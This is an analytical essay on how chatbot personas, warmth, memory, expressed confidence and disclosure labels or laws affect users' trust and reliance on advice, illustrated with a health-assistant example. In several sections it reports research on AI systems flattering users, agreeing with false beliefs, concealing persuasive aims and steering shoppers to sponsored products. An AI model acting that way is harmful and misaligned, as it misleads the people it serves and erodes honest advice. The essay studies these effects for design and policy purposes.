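A chatbot's confidence mainly affects how competent it seems, and perceived competence has some of the strongest links with trust and advice-taking in this research. The evidence about confident wording itself is less direct, because neither Kadambi and colleagues nor Colombatto and Fleming isolated its effect.

Unlike a chatbot's name or voice, its expressed confidence can vary from one answer to the next, so it can help users tell good advice from bad. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 are right. If it sounds equally sure of them all, a user who follows every answer makes 20 mistakes. Now suppose it sounds sure of 70 answers, of which 67 are right, and unsure of the other 30, of which 13 are right. A user who checks only the 30 can catch 17 of the 20 mistakes.

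A persona that is "always calm and reassuring" hides when the chatbot is uncertain. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives wrong medication doses as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of such errors (OpenAI, 2025). This only works if the uncertainty is real, because adding "I could be mistaken" to every reply helps users no more than never adding it.

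### Memory of the user

Giving a chatbot memory can change several of users' beliefs about it at once. Gray and colleagues' respondents treated memory as part of agency, but a chatbot that remembers the name of a user's daughter may also seem to care about him. It may also give better advice because it remembers that he is allergic to penicillin. If users follow a chatbot's suggestions more often once it has memory, some of the increase may therefore be justified.

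The October 2026 version of the Model Spec contains new guidance on how a model should use a person's history. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should use the history to adjust its replies, but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of a request or reveal private information. Where possible, the model should work the history into its replies silently or naturally.

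If a chatbot uses remembered facts without mentioning them, its memory is less noticeable as a human-like cue, but users also can't see what the advice depends on. If the chatbot wrongly remembers that Ben's doctor planned to take him off the tablets, Ben can correct it only if the reply mentions the plan. For health advice, it makes sense for the chatbot to state the remembered facts that affect the answer and leave out those that only show familiarity. This recommendation is based on reasoning, not experiments.

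### Warmth, and what it does to the advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as how much its output leads users to infer positive intent. The effect of warmth on users is uncertain but worrying. A warmer style made people agree with more wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, and a more conversational style made false health claims more believable. However, Oleksa's small thesis found no clear effect on how much weight people gave to advice.

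A persona can also change the advice a chatbot gives. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warmer models the same factual and medical questions.

The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions and 4.9 points on trivia, and it averaged 7.4 points after adjustment for the model and the set. The article's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average for plain questions. The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

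- With no personal remarks, it was 7.4 points.
- When the user expressed sadness, it was 11.9 points.
- When the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, it was 5.2 points.
- When the user stated a false belief, it was about 11 points.

A warm model would thus give its least reliable answers to users in distress, who are also among the people whose beliefs or actions seemed most likely to go wrong in the Claude conversations. People who treat a chatbot as an authority were at higher risk too, but warmth training does not seem to make a model's answers to them especially unreliable.

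Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, and refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

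Most designers create a persona by giving instructions to an existing model rather than by training it. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested this approach on three models, accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for another.

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at being both warm and accurate. Companies may also train models more carefully, for example on replies that disagree kindly. But the problem has also occurred outside experiments. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a personality update to GPT-4o after it made the model too agreeable. Designers should therefore test a chatbot's accuracy after adding the persona, and include questions from users who sound sad or are already mistaken.

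### For and against human-like personas

Reinecke and colleagues call anthropomorphism in language models a "double-edged sword". The human-like qualities that keep a student working or comfort someone can also lead people to rely on a chatbot when it is wrong.

There are good reasons to make a chatbot human-like. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of the ethics of human-like design and mention that it may help people who find formal systems intimidating and make lessons easier to follow. Some of the work they reviewed argues that it can support well-being or recovery from trauma. If people find a health assistant too unpleasant to use, it can't persuade them to keep taking their tablets. The review also cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' responses, including attitudes, trust and behaviour.

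But a chatbot may not need to claim a mind to provide these benefits. Plain language, patience and signs that it has understood the question could provide much of the same benefit. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, showing an understanding of users' feelings was enough to raise trust. Human-like cues can also backfire. Ferrario and colleagues cite research in which such cues made angry users angrier or experienced users frustrated.

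The arguments against giving a chatbot a human-like persona concern deception, overreliance, and who bears the harm from mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a company may gain from the engagement such a persona brings, while users and institutions bear the harm. A company that judges its persona by how long people stay could easily miss this harm, because people who have been misled often give good ratings.

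Defenders of personas that claim feelings can reply that a plainer persona would prevent only part of this. In the emergency and drone experiments, machines without a human shape had most of the influence that the humanoid had. That is a good reason not to expect too much from a plain persona, but it only weakly supports having a chatbot claim feelings, because those experiments lasted about an hour and the worst cases involving companion chatbots developed over months.

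Another reply is that adults should be free to choose the chatbot they like, which is a reasonable argument when the choice is only about tone. But someone who selects a "friendly" setting probably isn't agreeing to more medical errors, and may not know that a friendlier style can come with them. Unless the developer has shown that the chatbot is just as accurate in the new style, the user hasn't made an informed choice.

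On balance, the evidence favours friendly, understandable wording over a persona with an inner life. This is harder to apply to companion apps, because the apparent relationship is the product. Their designers can still avoid claims that make it harder for users to leave or disagree, such as "I'd be heartbroken if you stopped talking to me".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Human agency" means the user's ability to understand and choose, not the agency people perceive in the model.

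The honesty value is the most relevant to how a model presents itself. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Applied to personas, this would rule out "I spent all night thinking about you" from a chatbot that does nothing between messages, and "I've checked your records" from one that has no access to them. The second claim may be more dangerous because it gives even a user like Ana, who sees no mind in the chatbot, a false reason to trust it.

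The 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Neither term is likely to affect users' compliance much unless it changes what they see on the screen.

OpenAI's removal of most of its style rules may matter more. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now depend more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects to the removal of "kindness" and "love humanity", arguing that they were never just matters of style. The research on warmth training supports part of this objection, since it shows that a model's style is hard to separate from the substance of its answers. But it also suggests that telling a model to be kinder could make it less accurate.

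The Model Spec's guidance on human agency fits the evidence from real conversations well. In one passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should tell a user that they might regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. Some users in the Claude conversations expressed this kind of regret. However, the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

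Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules. It leaves open whether Claude has any kind of experience. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable contexts. The constitution also says Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even when playing a persona with another name.

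Telling people that they are talking to an AI is worth doing for honesty's sake, but the experiments on dishonest and immoral advice suggest that it does little to reduce compliance. Letting a model express emotions could make users see it as more capable of feeling, even if it adds that it is unsure whether it feels anything. Having the model flatly deny that it has feelings might avoid that effect, but Anthropic would regard the denial as claiming more certainty than anyone has. The designer of a health assistant can avoid this dilemma by having the assistant discuss its own nature only when a user asks.

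### Three drafts of a health assistant's reply

Suppose Ben writes that he feels well and asks whether he still needs his blood pressure tablets. These three replies give him the same correct advice:

- Impersonal: "High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so feeling well does not mean the tablets are unnecessary. Do not stop them without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist."
- Warm, without claims to feel: "It's natural to wonder about that when you feel well. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, though, so feeling well doesn't mean you can do without the tablets. Please don't stop them without speaking to your doctor or pharmacist."
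- Companion-like: "I'm so glad you asked me, Ben. I've been worried about you since you told me about your dad's stroke. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so feeling well doesn't mean you can do without the tablets. I want you around for a long time, so please don't stop them without speaking to your doctor or pharmacist."

A rough calculation shows how the first two styles could compare over 1,000 questions. It assumes, using invented figures, that the impersonal assistant gets 200 answers wrong and that users follow half of its wrong answers and 70% of its right ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm style raised a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to 67%, which doubles the odds. Doubling the odds for right answers too, as their less certain result suggests, raises 70% to about 83%. The last row adds the 8.6-point increase in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found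 on medical questions.

| Style | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 200 | 100 | 560 |
| Warm, equally accurate | 200 | 134 | 664 |
| Warm, less accurate | 286 | 192 | 593 |

If warmth leaves accuracy unchanged, users follow 104 more right answers and 34 more wrong ones. Warmth then does more good than harm unless following a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as following a right one does good. If warmth also makes the assistant less accurate, users follow 33 more right answers and 92 more wrong ones. The case for a warm health assistant therefore depends heavily on whether its designers can keep it accurate.

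The evidence for the effect on users is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from trivia questions, where nothing was at stake, and from a style much more effusive than the warm draft. The evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from older models that were given a persona through training, and a persona written as instructions would probably reduce accuracy less.

There isn't enough evidence to add a row for the companion-like draft. It combines a claimed feeling, a wish, a memory and warmth, whose effects could work against one another. The following predictions are guesses. At first, Ben might find it odd that a program worries about him and trust it less. After a year of daily conversation, he might keep taking his tablets partly to please it, which would be good for his health. But if the same companion told him he could stop taking them, he might be less likely to ask a pharmacist,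 because that would mean doubting a friend.

For a health assistant, the warm draft that doesn't claim to have feelings is a reasonable starting point, provided it proves as accurate as the impersonal one. Designers could then randomly assign people to one of the three styles and ask them to use the assistant to advise an imaginary patient, with some of its answers deliberately wrong. The number of people who follow the wrong answers would be a better basis for choosing a persona than how much people like it.

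## Writing warnings that describe the chatbot as a tool

Designers who have settled on a persona can still add a warning. Suppose the company behind Ben's health assistant keeps the warm draft and puts a line of text above the chat. It could choose any of these:

- "This is not a person."
- "This is a tool."
- "This can be wrong."
- "Check this now. Ask a pharmacist before you stop taking a tablet."

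These messages target different beliefs, though people often treat them as the same. "This is not a person" corrects the belief that a human is typing the replies. "This is a tool" also denies that the chatbot thinks, feels or has aims, so it targets perceived agency, experience and intent. "This can be wrong" targets perceived competence. "Check this now" doesn't have to change any belief, because Ben can ring the pharmacist and still think the chatbot is clever and kind.

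Ben already knows that he is talking to a program, so he would learn nothing new from the warning "this is not a person." The warning "this is a tool" contradicts something he believes, but it will protect him only if it changes his mind about the chatbot and that changes what he does about his tablets.

### Videos about machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* contains the most direct test of tool framing. In the study, 470 people were randomly assigned to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. They then rated language models on 40 mental capacities. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, the tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests, and the companion video presented language models as social partners.

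The companion video raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities, but the tool and machine videos had no reliable effect. People who watched the companion video rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at an average of 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the other three groups. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. The emotional ratings had little room to fall, but the cognitive ratings could have dropped much further. It may be easier to persuade people that a chatbot has a mind than to persuade them that it doesn't.

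The tool video did affect other attitudes. People who watched it trusted the models' answers more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). Trust among people who watched no video fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. The tool video also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39, compared with 4.70 without a video). This increase may come more from the tips than from the word "tool", but a company that calls its chatbot a tool will usually also say what it is good for.

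Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected reliance. In this study, 604 new participants watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta 74% of the time after the tool video, 75% after the machine video, 77% after the companion video and 76% without a video. Chance could easily explain these differences (p = 0.49).

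This doesn't show that beliefs about the chatbot's mind are irrelevant. In an exploratory analysis, people who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often (p = 0.01), while emotional ratings had no clear association with agreement (p = 0.22). Each extra point on the cognitive scale went with odds of agreeing about 1.18 times as high. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the ratings cause the agreement, and people would otherwise agree 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), the video should change the odds to:

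3 × 1.18^0.53 ≈ 3.27

This is an agreement rate of about 76.6%, an increase too small to detect with 150 people per group. If a five-minute video changes compliance this little, a one-line banner is unlikely to change it more through the same mechanism.

The machine video had one potentially useful effect. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched this video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups. Someone who knows that a model strings likely words together may be more likely to notice contradictions. In this experiment, that caution couldn't help people find the right answer, because Theta's right answers contained contradictions as often as its wrong ones. It wouldn't have helped Ben either, since the chatbot's advice about his tablets was wrong but consistent.

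Using the model may lower perceived agency more than describing it does. Among people who had watched the tool video, those who rated language models' cognitive capacities after answering the questions gave a rating of 4.79, compared with 5.33 for those who rated them before. The companion group showed a similar drop, but there was no reliable drop across all groups combined.

### Why calling a chatbot a tool could fail or backfire

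The idea that computers are social actors implies that people respond socially to things they know are machines. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it. If a user complies because refusing feels rude, telling them that the chatbot is a tool doesn't address their reason for complying.

Tool framing could also give Ben Ana's reason for trusting the chatbot, which is that a machine seems objective.

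If people follow a chatbot mainly because it seems competent, telling them it has no feelings doesn't address the reason they follow it. In the country experiment, people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT followed its advice less. If that link is causal, a banner saying "this chatbot has no feelings" could even make its factual advice slightly more persuasive.

Explaining how a chatbot works may also make users overconfident. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that warnings can give people a false sense of understanding the system, and cites research in which such a feeling made people rely more on AI advice. The tool and machine videos both made people more confident about using language models.

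The case for describing the chatbot as a tool is stronger when the harm is the belief that it is conscious, as in many of the delusions that users and relatives have reported. But a user who is already convinced may think the company is using the warning to hide the truth. Some Claude users believed that the AI's maker was abusing it, and they might see "this is a tool" as more abuse. The warning is therefore more likely to help before the belief forms than after.

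### AI labels and persuasion

Researchers have tested "this is not a person" more than the other messages, and early results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, mentions an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. In another, an AI label made the source seem less competent but didn't change how people rated the advice or whether they meant to use it. A better test is to measure people's opinions before and after they read an argument.

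*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels with 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95% of the people who saw it believed it. However, the label called the AI an expert, which may have made it seem more competent and hidden a negative effect of the word "AI".

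In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plainer label in live conversations. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for, the method to use and the order to conceal its goal.

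| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made almost no difference, and the experiment rules out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The likely reason is that the label gave people no new information, since 98–99% of each of the three groups knew they had talked to an AI.

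Quoting the chatbot's instructions halved the shift, but none of the four messages for Ben's health assistant does this. A warning of this kind concerns perceived intent, though the intent belongs to the people who set up the chatbot. A designer could write, "The company running this chatbot has told it to change your mind." The evidence for this warning is stronger than for any version of "this is a tool", but it has limited use in Ben's case. A health assistant that gets his tablets wrong usually does so by mistake, so there is no hidden aim to disclose.

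It is also unclear whether the disclosure made people better at judging arguments. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the arguments people resisted may have been good.

Short labels may not be enough to reveal a commercial aim. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 participants in total, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Labels modelled on those in online shops did not seem to make the persuasion clear to participants, who found the full explanation after the experiment more informative. An effective disclosure should probably say what the chatbot will try to get the user to do.

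### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings on harmful advice that people might easily meet in ordinary use. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. A banner above the chat carried one of three warnings, or there was no banner:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
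- The same warning, with a sentence saying that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot but not how much it influences them.

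The results support a weaker conclusion. The shorter flattery warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations (p = 0.035) and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 (p = 0.15). These effects are nearly the same size, though only the first is statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For both flattery warnings, the results can't rule out a reduction that large in people's belief that they were in the right. The results on repairing the relationship are clearer, since the longer warning could have helped by at most 0.09 standard deviations.

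Even if the warnings' effects are real, they are small. In the earlier live chat experiment, a sycophantic chatbot made people rate themselves 1.06 points more in the right than a less sycophantic one did. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a warning that lowered them by 0.09 standard deviations would undo about an eighth of that difference. Making the chatbot less sycophantic would therefore help far more than warning people. Neither flattery warning made people feel less understood by the chatbot, and the researchers suspect that part of the chatbot's influence comes from this feeling.

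### Whether reminders can hurt isolated users

Supporters of repeated reminders may accept that users know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Bores says that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it like a human anyway. On this view, a reminder is useful because it interrupts a growing attachment.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a 2026 opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may fail or do harm. They cite studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew weren't human, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human could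 make them lonelier.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human can hurt users who already know it, just as mentioning a death can hurt someone who is bereaved. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion and recognised that it wasn't human. When an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved as if for a person. Although the update caused this distress, not a reminder, the case is still a reason to put reminders outside the conversation, so that a companion that has been affectionate for a year doesn't suddenly say that it is only software.

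The opinion paper's most serious claim is that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, because a user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo notes that a young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message. This case is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reminder prompted the wish or would have strengthened it.

No trial appears to have tested reminders on isolated users, and the label experiments offer only indirect evidence. In both live chat experiments, an AI label had no detectable effect on how people felt about the chatbot, so it neither reduced attachment nor visibly upset anyone. But these participants had just met the chatbot and used it only once, so they had little attachment to lose. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. Until that research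 exists, it seems sensible to show a reminder at the start of a conversation and not just after a user has described feeling desperate, when a crisis line is more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is software.

### What disclosure laws require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their AI label on this rule.

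New York's rule on AI companions is more specific. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), the section of the law on notices, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. The law took effect in November 2025.

California requires a notice in fewer cases than New York. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) makes companies disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact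 Landmark AI Companion Laws*, injured users can sue under the California law, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's.

California has already decided to replace the rules for minors. In September 2026 the governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the signing). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must instead:

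- tell them periodically during long conversations that they are interacting with an AI, in language suited to a child
- limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- take reasonable measures to stop it discouraging them from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or another suitable adult

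The deletion has no start date of its own, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. The state may therefore require neither the old reminder nor the new one for the first half of 2027.

Little evidence supports the three-hour interval. Someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes three times a day would never reach it. In New York, that person would see the opening notice up to 365 times a year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

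The evidence for the wording is no better, since nearly everyone in the label experiments already knew what the notices say. California's older reminder also tells users to take a break, which could help even if the sentence about not being human does nothing, but no experiment has tested the two separately. The evidence for banning chatbots from claiming emotions is indirect. In the video experiments, presenting language models as companions led people to attribute more mental capacities to them, but presenting them as tools didn't lead people to attribute fewer. Stopping a chatbot from claiming to have a mind may therefore work better than letting it make the claim and adding a banner that denies it.

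### Warnings about a particular answer

None of these laws requires companies to tell adults when to check an answer. OpenAI shows the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" below the chat, and Reinecke asks whether that is enough. It probably isn't, since a small warning icon didn't lower trust in Liao and Sundar's health experiment. A more basic problem is that a permanent warning appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

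The impersonal assistant in the earlier calculation gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. If a permanent warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow any answer, they follow 20 fewer wrong answers but also 80 fewer right ones. If the warning instead appears beside only 300 answers, 150 of them wrong, and has the same effect on those, people follow 15 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer right ones. The selective warning prevents three-quarters as much harm as the permanent one, and people miss less than a fifth as much good advice.

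The assistant may not be able to detect which of its answers are wrong, but its designers can base warnings on what the user might do next. Stopping a medicine, changing a dose and ignoring chest pain are all decisions that someone else should check. For Ben, the warning could read: "Please don't stop or change a medicine because of this answer. Ring your pharmacist first." The warning doesn't mention minds or tools, so Ana and Ben get the same instruction. If the answer was right and they follow the warning, they will only have made an extra phone call.

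### How to test a warning

This wording is a suggestion, and a designer should test it before relying on it. A reasonable test has five steps:

1. Randomly assign people to see no warning, "This is a tool", or the instruction to ring a pharmacist. The chatbot must be the same for everyone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ensured this by never telling the chatbot's server which group a participant was in.
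2. Ask people to use the assistant to advise an imaginary patient, and make some of its answers wrong.
3. Measure perceived agency and perceived competence with separate questions, after participants have seen the warning but before they get the advice. A random half should skip these questions.
4. Count how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. Include everyone in the group they started in, even if they ignored the warning.
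5. Repeat the sessions over two weeks, with wrong answers in both the first and the last, to see whether the warning wears off.

If people follow just as many wrong answers after seeing "This is a tool", their ratings of the chatbot's agency will show whether the wording failed to lower that perception or lowered it without changing what they did.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 60% of people follow a particular wrong answer without a warning, and the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. The number per group is:

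n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50)²

n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384.2

Rounding up gives 385 people per group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three groups need 1,155 people, or about 1,450 if a fifth drop out over the two weeks.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,530 per group. The same 385 people per group would be enough to check that the warning doesn't stop too many people from following good advice. If 70% of people follow a right answer with or without the warning, the test would have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than about 8 points.

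Showing that a warning wears off takes more people. If the warning lowers the share of people who follow a wrong answer by 10 percentage points in the first session and has no effect in the last, a study needs about 760 people per group to detect the change, assuming that people's decisions in the two sessions are unrelated. It needs fewer if the same people tend to follow the chatbot both times.

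Companion apps need a separate test with socially isolated users. The test should measure loneliness and distress, and stop if either rises sharply. One group could see "You have been chatting for a while. Time for a break?" and another could see the same message with "Remember that this is not a person" added. If the shorter message reduces dependence just as well, there is no need to risk using the longer one.
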